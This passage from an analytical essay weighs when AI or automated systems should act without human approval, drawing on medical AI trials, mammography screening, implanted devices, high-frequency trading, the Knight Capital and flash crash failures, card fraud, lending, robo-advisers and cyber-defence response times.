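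The researchers then worked out who should decide each case when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. Even if it costs vastly more, radiologists should be involved in only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists outperform the AI only where it isn't confident. Compared with leaving every case to unaided radiologists, the most accurate division reduces errors and saves $4.90 per patient.

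This is good evidence for dividing cases, but the best division depends on how well the radiologists combine the evidence. If they did so correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. Feedback might help them learn to do this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that human-AI teams did relatively better in studies where participants learned the outcome after each case. Explanations from the AI tended to help when participants got this feedback and to hurt when they didn't.

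### Blood clots in a working hospital system

Radiologists who use an AI for years may behave differently from those who use one only in an experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at a large academic health system. The scans came from before and after the health system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. Once the AI was in use, radiologists agreed with it 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% when it found one.

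Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Fear of blame for a missed clot could also have made them more willing to agree. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, so the fall could mean that automation neglect wore off or that automation bias set in. Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

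Radiologists who had access to the AI's result gave the same answer as the AI on 96.7% of scans, so letting the AI decide alone could raise or lower the share of correct diagnoses by at most 3.3 percentage points. Only the AI reported a clot on 1.7% of scans, and only the radiologist did on 1.6%. These disagreements are still serious for the patients concerned, because more than 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die. In about 1,000 of the 62,915 scans in the AI period, only the radiologist reported a clot.

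To check which reading was right, the researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found none in 54% of the second scans. When only the AI had reported one, both found none in 65% and both found a clot in 31%.

These results are weak evidence about the first diagnosis. Only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan, so each group where the radiologist and the AI had disagreed includes only a few dozen of them. Doctors also choose which patients to scan again, and a clot can clear or form between scans. The 31% figure suggests that radiologists sometimes wrongly reject the AI's findings, but it can't show whether their corrections do more good than harm.

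### Redesigning the consultation

Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, and some of the researchers suspected that this was because the doctors lacked practice in using a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues kept the same written cases and scoring system but changed how doctors and GPT-4 worked together.

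In the new design, the doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss it before giving a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after forming their own.

| | 2024 trial (medians) | 2026 trial, AI first (means) | 2026 trial, AI second (means) |
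|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Gain from advice | 2 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| Gain from removal | 16 points | 2 points | 5 points |

With a redesigned consultation, doctors using the AI seem to have achieved most of the gain that had previously come from removing them. The AI's own performance hardly changed, with a median score of 92% in the first trial and about 90% in the second. The 16-point gain therefore can't all be credited to autonomy, because better instructions to the chatbot could also provide most of it.

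There are two reasons for caution. Doctors in the later trial had more experience with generative AI; only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Also, the lack of a statistically significant difference between the scores of doctors with AI and AI alone doesn't prove that they were equal. AI alone had the highest average, and the researchers scored only 30 of its answers.

The order also affected the AI. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them even though it had been told to work independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, and hiding the AI's result until the doctor has answered.

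Seeing the AI's answer first may still produce better decisions on average. Doctors who did so scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies and likewise found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first (abstract in Fitton, 2025, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*). AI improved clinicians' performance, with larger gains for junior clinicians than senior ones, but the teams rarely achieved full complementarity.

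This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice that reviewers should form their own judgement first, because doctors who see the AI's answer first may simply follow it more often. Following it raises their scores as long as the AI is usually right, but also makes them worse at catching its mistakes.

A randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnoses. Doctors who received sound advice had a diagnostic accuracy of 84.9%. For the other doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases, and accuracy was 73.3%. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the three sound cases, they scored about 62% on the three flawed ones.

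The trial shows that doctors are an unreliable safeguard, but not that they should be removed. An AI acting alone on the same advice would have made all three mistakes, whereas the doctors often avoided them. The comparison depends too on how often doctors go wrong when the advice is right, which the trial doesn't show. An AI that erred in half its cases would also be far worse than the ones hospitals are considering.

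Newer models outperform unaided doctors by large margins. According to epocrates, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. As with the mammography claims, this doesn't measure how well doctors could do with the same model. Describing these written cases as "AI alone" also overstates what the AI does. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the case descriptions already contained the patient's history, examination and test results, so someone had done much of a doctor's work before the AI began.

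### Asking the doctor, then letting the AI decide

In most experiments, a doctor receives the AI's opinion. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) also tested the reverse in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Eleven experienced radiologists looked at brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would light up if the patient received it. A good prediction could spare some patients the injection. In one design, the radiologist saw the AI's prediction and then decided. In the other, the AI used the radiologist's prediction and confidence to produce the final answer.

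| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI that receives the radiologist's prediction | 84.1% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the reader gets right.)

The AI alone is about 8 points more accurate than a radiologist who has the AI's help. Adding the radiologist's opinion to the AI raises accuracy by another 1.7 points, though the margins of error are wide enough that this gain could be chance. If the gain is real, the radiologists knew something useful but were poor at judging when to rely on it, and the AI could use their knowledge without giving them the final decision.

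*Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a similar result for language models, whose diagnoses of complex cases improved when physicians contributed. This kind of design suits hospitals that care mainly about accuracy. It doesn't save doctors time, because they must still examine every case. Doctors might also change their answers to influence the result, for example by exaggerating a warning they expect the AI to discount. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem for future research.

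The task also favoured the AI. Radiologists don't normally have to guess what a scan with dye would show, and the researchers had trained the model specifically to do it. The 8-point gain may be much smaller in radiologists' everyday work.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The largest trials are in breast screening, and the most important difference between them is whether a radiologist reads every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the rest, an AI scored the cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read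 those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next one is due. This is a better measure than the number of cancers that screening finds, because some of those would never have harmed the patient.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
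| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the margin of error ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that the new design is unlikely to be much worse, but it doesn't show that the design prevents interval cancers. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, earlier results showed that radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers.

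Every scan in MASAI was read by at least one radiologist. The trial supports giving radiologists an AI and dropping the second reader for most scans, but it didn't test removing radiologists entirely.

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) did test that in a trial of 31,301 women run from Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists read every scan in the usual way. In a parallel process, the AI cleared the scans it classified as low risk with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 scans alone and left 11,384 for the radiologists. The process with AI also found more cancers overall, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more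 breast cancers, reduces workload*.

Those extra cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists still read, because the AI detects no cancer in a scan it clears. The hospital's direct gain from removing the radiologists was their time. A design closer to MASAI, with one radiologist for each low-risk scan, would have saved half as many readings.

| Radiologists per low-risk scan | Radiologists per other scan | Total readings |
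|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | 62,602 |
| One | Two | 42,685 |
| None | Two | 22,768 |

Whether to remove the last human reader depends on how many cancers that reader would find. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates this from 99,489 past examinations in Norway. If an AI had cleared every scan with a risk score of 1 to 5, radiologists would have avoided 55,150 examinations, and the AI would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found, or about one for every 3,700 scans it cleared. Clearing scores of 6 and 7 as well would have avoided another 15,297 examinations but missed six more cancers, or about one for every 2,550. Letting the AI clear riskier scans therefore means missing more cancers per examination avoided.

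If a reading costs $10, keeping one radiologist on the scans that scored 1 to 5 would cost about $37,000 per cancer if the radiologist found all 15, and more in practice because a single radiologist would miss some. Some health systems would pay that, but others might find more cancers by using the same radiologists elsewhere.

The JAMA essay by Emanuel and his co-authors excludes radiology from its case for autonomy, yet clearing normal mammograms is one of the few kinds of medical autonomy that researchers have tested on thousands of real patients. Larger trials can measure rare missed cancers more precisely. In November 2026, England launched one that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will assess AI-assisted tools, so it will measure the effect of removing the last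 radiologist only if AI alone reads some scans.

### What happens to doctors' skills

If doctors lose skill as they come to rely on AI, as the endoscopists may have done, a one-hour session with written cases can't detect it. Agreement rates in a hospital can't detect it either, because radiologists will agree with a good AI more often whether they have learned to trust it or forgotten how to challenge it.

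The risk differs between designs. Radiologists in MASAI still saw every kind of scan, but the AI's risk score and marks guided them, so they had less practice at searching an image unaided. In the Spanish design, they would read only 36% of scans, and cancer would be nearly three times as common in those scans as in screening overall. Jia and colleagues warn that radiologists who read so few ordinary scans might start to over-diagnose.

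Doctors' loss of skill does the most damage when they are supposed to catch the AI's errors. If the AI clears low-risk scans alone, radiologists can get worse at reading those scans without causing harm until the AI fails or a software update makes it less accurate.

### Devices that can't wait for a doctor

Some medical devices have to act alone, however good a doctor's judgement is. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls with every minute that passes without a shock. The device can usually deliver one in well under a minute. An alarm telling the patient to get help would be of little use, because the patient couldn't respond and an ambulance would take minutes to arrive.

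Nearly all the benefit of the automatic shock therefore comes from removing the human. The device has to recognise the rhythm well enough and much sooner than a cardiologist could, but it doesn't have to be more accurate. Doctors still control it by choosing in advance which rhythms it should treat, and they review its records afterwards. It sometimes shocks a conscious patient whose fast heartbeat is harmless, which can be painful. Doctors can make this less likely by setting the device to wait a little longer before acting, which uses some of the available time to improve accuracy.

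Automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes allows more time for each decision. A sensor under the skin typically estimates the patient's glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and a program adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Insulin works over hours, so a person who is awake could often approve each change in time. But many readings come while the person is asleep, and a system that only gave advice would have to wake them or leave the dose unchanged until morning. Removing the human therefore improves glucose control at night and spares the person constant small decisions during the day.

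Most of these systems still require users to enter meals. Food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so a program that waits for the sensor to detect a meal responds late. The user knows about the meal beforehand and can enter it in time. A pump can stop delivering insulin when glucose is falling, but it can't take back a dose, so a faulty reading that causes an overdose is more dangerous than one that briefly interrupts delivery. Designers can therefore let the program pause insulin freely but limit how much it may add without the user's approval.

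## Speed and trading: when the clock rules out a human decision

An implanted defibrillator has to act alone because no doctor could respond before the patient died. Advocates of autonomy often make a similar argument about finance, where computers react thousands of times faster than people. To test such an argument, add up the steps a person would need and compare the total with the time budget, which runs from the first detectable sign of an event to the last moment at which acting still helps. A person can decide the individual case only if:

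detection + alert + understanding + decision + execution ≤ time budget

Understanding is the step people most easily forget. A trader may notice a warning within a second but then need ten minutes to find out what has gone wrong.

If the steps don't fit, nobody can usefully approve the action. Three further questions determine how much control people have to give up:

- Could a person decide the rule beforehand? Doctors do this when they choose which heart rhythms a defibrillator should treat.
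- Could a harmless holding action buy time? If a machine can pause events without doing damage, a person can make the decision that follows.
- Does nature set the deadline, or does an institution that could change it? Nobody can extend the time a patient survives without a heartbeat, but an exchange can rewrite its trading rules.

Time budgets in finance range from millionths of a second to years.

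| Decision | Rough time budget | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an outdated price on an exchange | Microseconds (millionths of a second) | The exchange's rules and rival firms |
| Stopping a faulty trading program | Seconds to minutes | How fast the losses grow |
| Blocking a card payment | Seconds | The payment system |
| Approving a loan | Hours or days | The borrower's plans and rival lenders |
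| Adjusting a long-term portfolio | Usually no deadline | The client |

### A race to trade on an old price

A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell a share. It earns the spread, the small difference between its two prices, but it can lose money whenever the share's value changes. In an invented example:

1. A market maker's offer to sell a share at $100.01 is waiting on the exchange.
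2. The price of a related investment jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth $100.06. The offer at $100.01 is out of date, or stale.
3. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, rival firms' computers send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gains 5 cents a share and the market maker loses 5 cents.

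Economists call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Nobody in the race has secret information, and the market maker usually loses even if its computers are as fast as everyone else's. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) explains that when *N* equally fast firms race, with the market maker trying to cancel and the rest trying to buy, the market maker loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or four times in five when there are five firms.

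Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they don't show these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the failed ones, which covered about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015.

| Races in the 100 largest UK shares | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 |
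| Most common winning margin | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | About 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |

A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on. Even when Aquilina and colleagues counted messages up to 3 milliseconds apart as part of the same race, a person would have been more than 60 times too slow. A person advised to cancel a quote would act too late, so nearly all the benefit of automatic cancellation for the market maker comes from removing the human.

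Investors may not benefit from the extra speed, because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose in races. In Budish's simplified model, the spread *s* settles where

(investors per minute) × *s*/2 = (price jumps per minute) × (average gain from sniping after a jump)

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what the fast firms win. Suppose the value jumps by 16 cents once a minute, and 15 investors a minute each trade one share. The two sides balance at a spread of 2 cents. Investors pay 1 cent each, or 15 cents in all. The sniper gains the same 15 cents, which is the 16-cent jump minus the 1 cent by which the old price already differed from the old value.

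Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London data that races cost investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Ending the races would cut the cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17%. Assuming other markets resemble London's, they put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion).

Firms spend heavily to win these races. In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, according to Budish. Faster links soon made it obsolete. If every firm buys the same improvement, none gains an advantage, and in Budish's model investors pay for all the spending on speed.

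Automated trading can leave investors better off than human traders would, even if not every further increase in speed helps them. Aquilina and colleagues credit the move to electronic markets with clear reductions in trading costs, but most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

### Changing the deadline

In a December 2013 paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, then match them all at a single price.

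With an auction every second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, which is one hundred-thousandth of the interval. Even then, several firms would usually bid for the stale offer. The exchange would favour the highest bid rather than the earliest, so competition would push the price towards $100.06 and the market maker would lose little or nothing.

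The need to react within microseconds therefore comes largely from market design, and exchanges or regulators could remove it. A single trading firm can't, because if it slows down while the exchange's rules stay the same, its rivals will trade against its outdated prices.

Batch auctions still wouldn't give people enough time to set prices. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites an estimate that an interval of a few seconds works best for a typical large American stock. A trader watching one stock might keep up with an auction every five seconds, but a market maker dealing in 500 stocks would have to set 100 prices a second.

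Batching also has drawbacks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that even the most urgent trader has to wait half an interval on average. In a continuous market, every trade reveals a price that others can use, but a batch market reveals prices only when it clears. Some existing batch venues avoid this problem by using prices from continuous markets, which they couldn't do if every market switched to batching. The review concludes that batching replaces the problem of the speed race with that of slower price discovery. Major exchanges have not adopted the proposal, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), although some have tested related ideas.

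Taiwan's stock exchange made the reverse change in 2020, switching from auctions to continuous trading. It had held an auction every five seconds since 2014, and was the only major market to do so throughout the trading day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that market makers lost substantially more to better-informed or faster traders after the switch, as the theory of sniping predicts. Other trading costs fell, but this made up for only part of the increase. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage.

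Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the same switch as a success, citing more trading, narrower spreads, steadier prices and better price discovery. Citadel Securities is itself a market maker, so it has a stake in how exchanges run. The switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the firm used Hong Kong as a comparison, which works only if the pandemic affected both markets similarly. The rise in volume can't settle the dispute, because every successful snipe counts as a trade.

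The Taiwanese evidence supports the claim that continuous trading creates more sniping, but not the stronger claim that batch auctions are better overall. It is also of little use for judging much shorter auction intervals. Overall market quality improved when Taiwan earlier cut its interval from 25 seconds to five, so some of the disadvantage of batching may come from waiting too long between auctions.

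### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which Gwern cites, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On August 1 of that year, a faulty program cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a software update.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied its new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight no longer used. The eighth server still had the old code, so the switch turned that function back on there. The function used to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had since moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and never retested the function, so it kept sending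 orders.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell.

No person could have approved those trades individually, because even at one a second, without a break, it would have taken 46 days. But people had much more time to act earlier. A second technician could have checked the servers in the days before the launch. On the morning of the launch, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

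Once trading began, senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating but couldn't quickly identify their source. Their monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it, didn't display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

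Knight's trading program was nominally under supervised autonomy, but staff lacked the information and the clear procedure they needed to use their power to stop it. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect the program, but not enough to diagnose it while it was still trading.

An automatic limit would have helped far more than a faster supervisor. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the program almost immediately. A person would have set the limit in advance, and the computer would have enforced it. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have preset limits that prevent excessive orders, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

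### The flash crash and the five-second pause

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 also began with an instruction that omitted an important condition. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

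Because the program tied its sales to trading volume, it would sell faster if other firms traded more, even into a falling market. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash. They and the other firms that trade in and out of the market within a day never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash therefore shows that people can't assume such programs will buy enough to stop a fall, but it isn't evidence that the programs malfunctioned. The seller's staff had minutes to intervene, and a minimum price in the original instruction would have stopped the program without them.

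An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when a cascade of sales threatened to push the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, which worked much like one of Budish and colleagues' batches. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

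A pause is a useful holding action because the computer only has to detect that the price is moving dangerously fast, not estimate what a share is worth. Five seconds leaves people little time to investigate, but it gives buyers and their programs a chance to place orders before the next trade.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said its safeguards had worked as designed. But the pause covered only one market. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:08.

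In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for all US stock markets. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The halt gives a person time to look for the cause and change or cancel an order. Someone who urgently needs cash can't sell during the halt, but a five-minute wait usually costs less than a sale at 60% below the normal price.

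Budish and colleagues argue that batch auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting on each side of the market. If so, exchanges would need emergency pauses less often. But a large enough sale could still overwhelm the buyers in an auction, so batching wouldn't replace limits on individual programs.

### Card fraud: asking the customer

When a shopper taps a card, the bank has a few seconds to accept or refuse the payment. An analyst can't investigate in that time, so the bank's program has to act first. A refusal gives the bank time to clear up the problem, after which the shopper can try again, but it still harms someone stranded at a petrol station.

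The bank can often involve the cardholder, who is better informed than an analyst. Suppose a program flags 100 purchases, of which 20 are fraudulent. Refusing them all stops the fraud but also blocks 80 honest purchases. If the bank instead messages each cardholder's phone, and 90% of the honest customers confirm in time, it blocks only eight honest purchases. It still stops all 20 frauds, as long as the thieves don't have the phones. Removing the cardholder from this decision would make it less accurate.

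The deadline also depends on how the shop and bank operate. A thief who buys a television in a shop may be gone in a minute, but an online shop can hold a suspicious parcel until the afternoon. A bank that makes transfers instantly has to rely on its program to catch fraud, while one that delays large payments to new recipients gives an analyst time to call the customer. Faster payments are useful, but a bank that offers them has chosen to give people less time to check.

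### Lending: separating the prediction from the decision

A loan officer can read an AI's estimate of default risk and still answer within a day. Deciding in one second helps the lender only if applicants would otherwise go elsewhere, or if the loan is too small to justify the officer's time. The rest of the AI's benefit comes from its prediction, which the officer can also use.

A lender could separate the benefit of the AI's prediction from the benefit of removing the officer by randomly assigning applications to officers who don't see the AI's estimate, officers who do, and the AI alone. It would have to keep the approval rate equal across the three groups, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges' release rates. Suppose default losses per 1,000 applications are $60,000 with unaided officers, $45,000 with officers who see the estimate, and $42,000 with the AI alone. Giving officers the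 estimate then saves $15,000, and removing them saves another $3,000.

If instant answers also bring in $5,000 of profit from borrowers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, that $5,000 is a benefit of speed. But the lender might get most of it while keeping its officers. The AI could approve the clearest applications immediately and send the rest to an officer, who could spend a day on them.

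Loan officers might use their discretion as badly as the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' hiring study. An officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, or may simply like the applicant. A lender could require officers to record a reason for each exception and later check which reasons predicted repayment. This check would be harder for the safe applicants whom officers refused than for the risky ones they approved, because of the selective-labels problem.

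### Investing: protection from the client's own decisions

A robo-adviser is an online service that chooses a mix of investments for a client and often buys and sells them automatically. Most clients are saving for something years away, so there is plenty of time for a person to decide. Automation may still help, because it can carry out a sensible plan when the client is too busy or too frightened to follow it.

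Suppose a client has $100,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. Shares fall by 20% while the bonds keep their value, leaving $48,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. To get back to 60%, the client has to buy $4,800 of shares. If share prices then recover fully, the cost of each possible response is:

| What the client does | Cost compared with buying at once |
|---|---|
| Approves the purchase after prices have risen 1% | $48 |
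| Refuses to buy more shares | $1,200 |
| Sells all the shares in a panic | $13,200 |

Waiting for the client's approval costs very little compared with a bad decision, which can cost hundreds of times as much. Any benefit of removing that approval therefore comes mainly from preventing the client's mistakes rather than from speed. A single recovery in share prices can't prove that the client was wrong to overrule the service, because refusing a trade or selling would have saved money if prices had kept falling.

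Automatic trading protects clients less than it appears to if they can still open an app and sell everything in a panic. A two-day wait before large sales would give them time to reconsider while leaving the final decision with them. But the service would need to make exceptions quickly, because a client who has lost a job may have a good reason to sell that the program has no record of.

Comparing a robo-adviser's clients with people who invest on their own can't show how much of the benefit comes from automation, because the clients also get a better plan. A fair test would give two groups the same plan and carry out the trades automatically for only one of them. The test should include a market fall, when the plan is hardest to follow.

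The same distinctions apply to AI agents that trade for their owners. The SEC's rule on preset limits covers customers' orders as well as a broker's own trading, so it applies to an agent that trades through a US broker, but it doesn't require a person to approve each order. The limits can stop an agent from repeating Knight's mistake, but not from gradually putting a family's savings into unsuitable investments. An agent built on a language model that takes several seconds to choose a share is too slow for races won by microseconds. If the family plans to hold the share for 20 years, the agent can usually wait until the evening for their approval.

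## Cyber defence: which responses cannot wait for an analyst

In trading, an exchange can often give people more time to respond by changing its rules, but in cyber defence the attacker sets the pace and may leave them no time. On January 25, 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, count at least 75,000 infected computers. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

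The number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At that rate, each minute of delay multiplies the infections by about 130. Code Red, an earlier worm, took 37 minutes to double, so its infections only tripled in an hour. Network staff responded quickly to Slammer, and many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

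However, people had months to protect their machines before the attack. Microsoft had already released a patch, and a machine with the patch was safe no matter how slowly its owner reacted that morning.

Defence involves six steps, and a person's delay matters much more at some of them than at others.

| Step | What it involves | What waiting for a person costs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Noticing signs of an intrusion | Nearly everything, because there are too many records to read |
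| Investigating | Working out what the attacker has reached | Little, once the attack has stopped spreading |
| Containing | Isolating machines and suspending accounts | Sometimes most of the benefit |
| Repairing | Writing and installing a fix for the flaw | Depends on how soon attackers will use the flaw |
| Restoring | Rebuilding machines and changing passwords | Little, because the work takes hours or days anyway |
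| Striking back | Disabling the attacker's computers | Little, and haste may hit the wrong target |

Software already does most of the detecting. The security company CrowdStrike picks out more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis but sends its customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. At a minute per lead, reading one day's leads would take about 29,000 analysts. Because detection changes nothing on the network, the software is only advising, and a person can still decide what to do about the remaining hundred or so notifications a day. An AI can also collect evidence for an investigation without approval, since reading records does little harm, and leave the decision to an analyst.

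### How fast intruders move

Most intruders break into one machine and then try to reach others that hold something valuable. The time they take to reach a second machine is called breakout time. Most figures for breakout time come from security vendors, whose products look more necessary when the times are short.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives this figure alongside earlier ones and other companies' measurements.

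| What the vendor timed | Time |
|---|---|
| Average breakout, CrowdStrike's 2018 report | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Average breakout in 2025, CrowdStrike | 29 minutes |
| Fastest breakout in 2025, CrowdStrike | 27 seconds |
| From break-in to stolen data in the fastest cases, Unit 42 | 72 minutes |
| An AI agent's complete attack on a decoy in July 2026, Amazon | 12 minutes 42 seconds |

CrowdStrike used to set defenders a target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to remove it. An analyst who met the first two targets would have 18 minutes left before the average intruder moved to another machine, long enough to approve isolating the first one. But this assumes that the analyst starts at once. If nine other alerts are waiting and each takes ten minutes, the analyst won't open this one for an hour and a half. No analyst can investigate an intrusion in 27 seconds.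 Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

Real responses can be much slower. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that reports security flaws. By its own figures, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The 19 minutes may not run from the break-in. Columbus dates the break-in to September 21, but *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) says the group noticed suspicious activity on September 24. The volunteers also had to gather in person, so a company with staff on duty should respond faster. DIVD credits its response team and the barriers between parts of its network with keeping the attackers from going deeper. Such barriers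 work however fast an attack moves and don't need a decision by a person or an AI.

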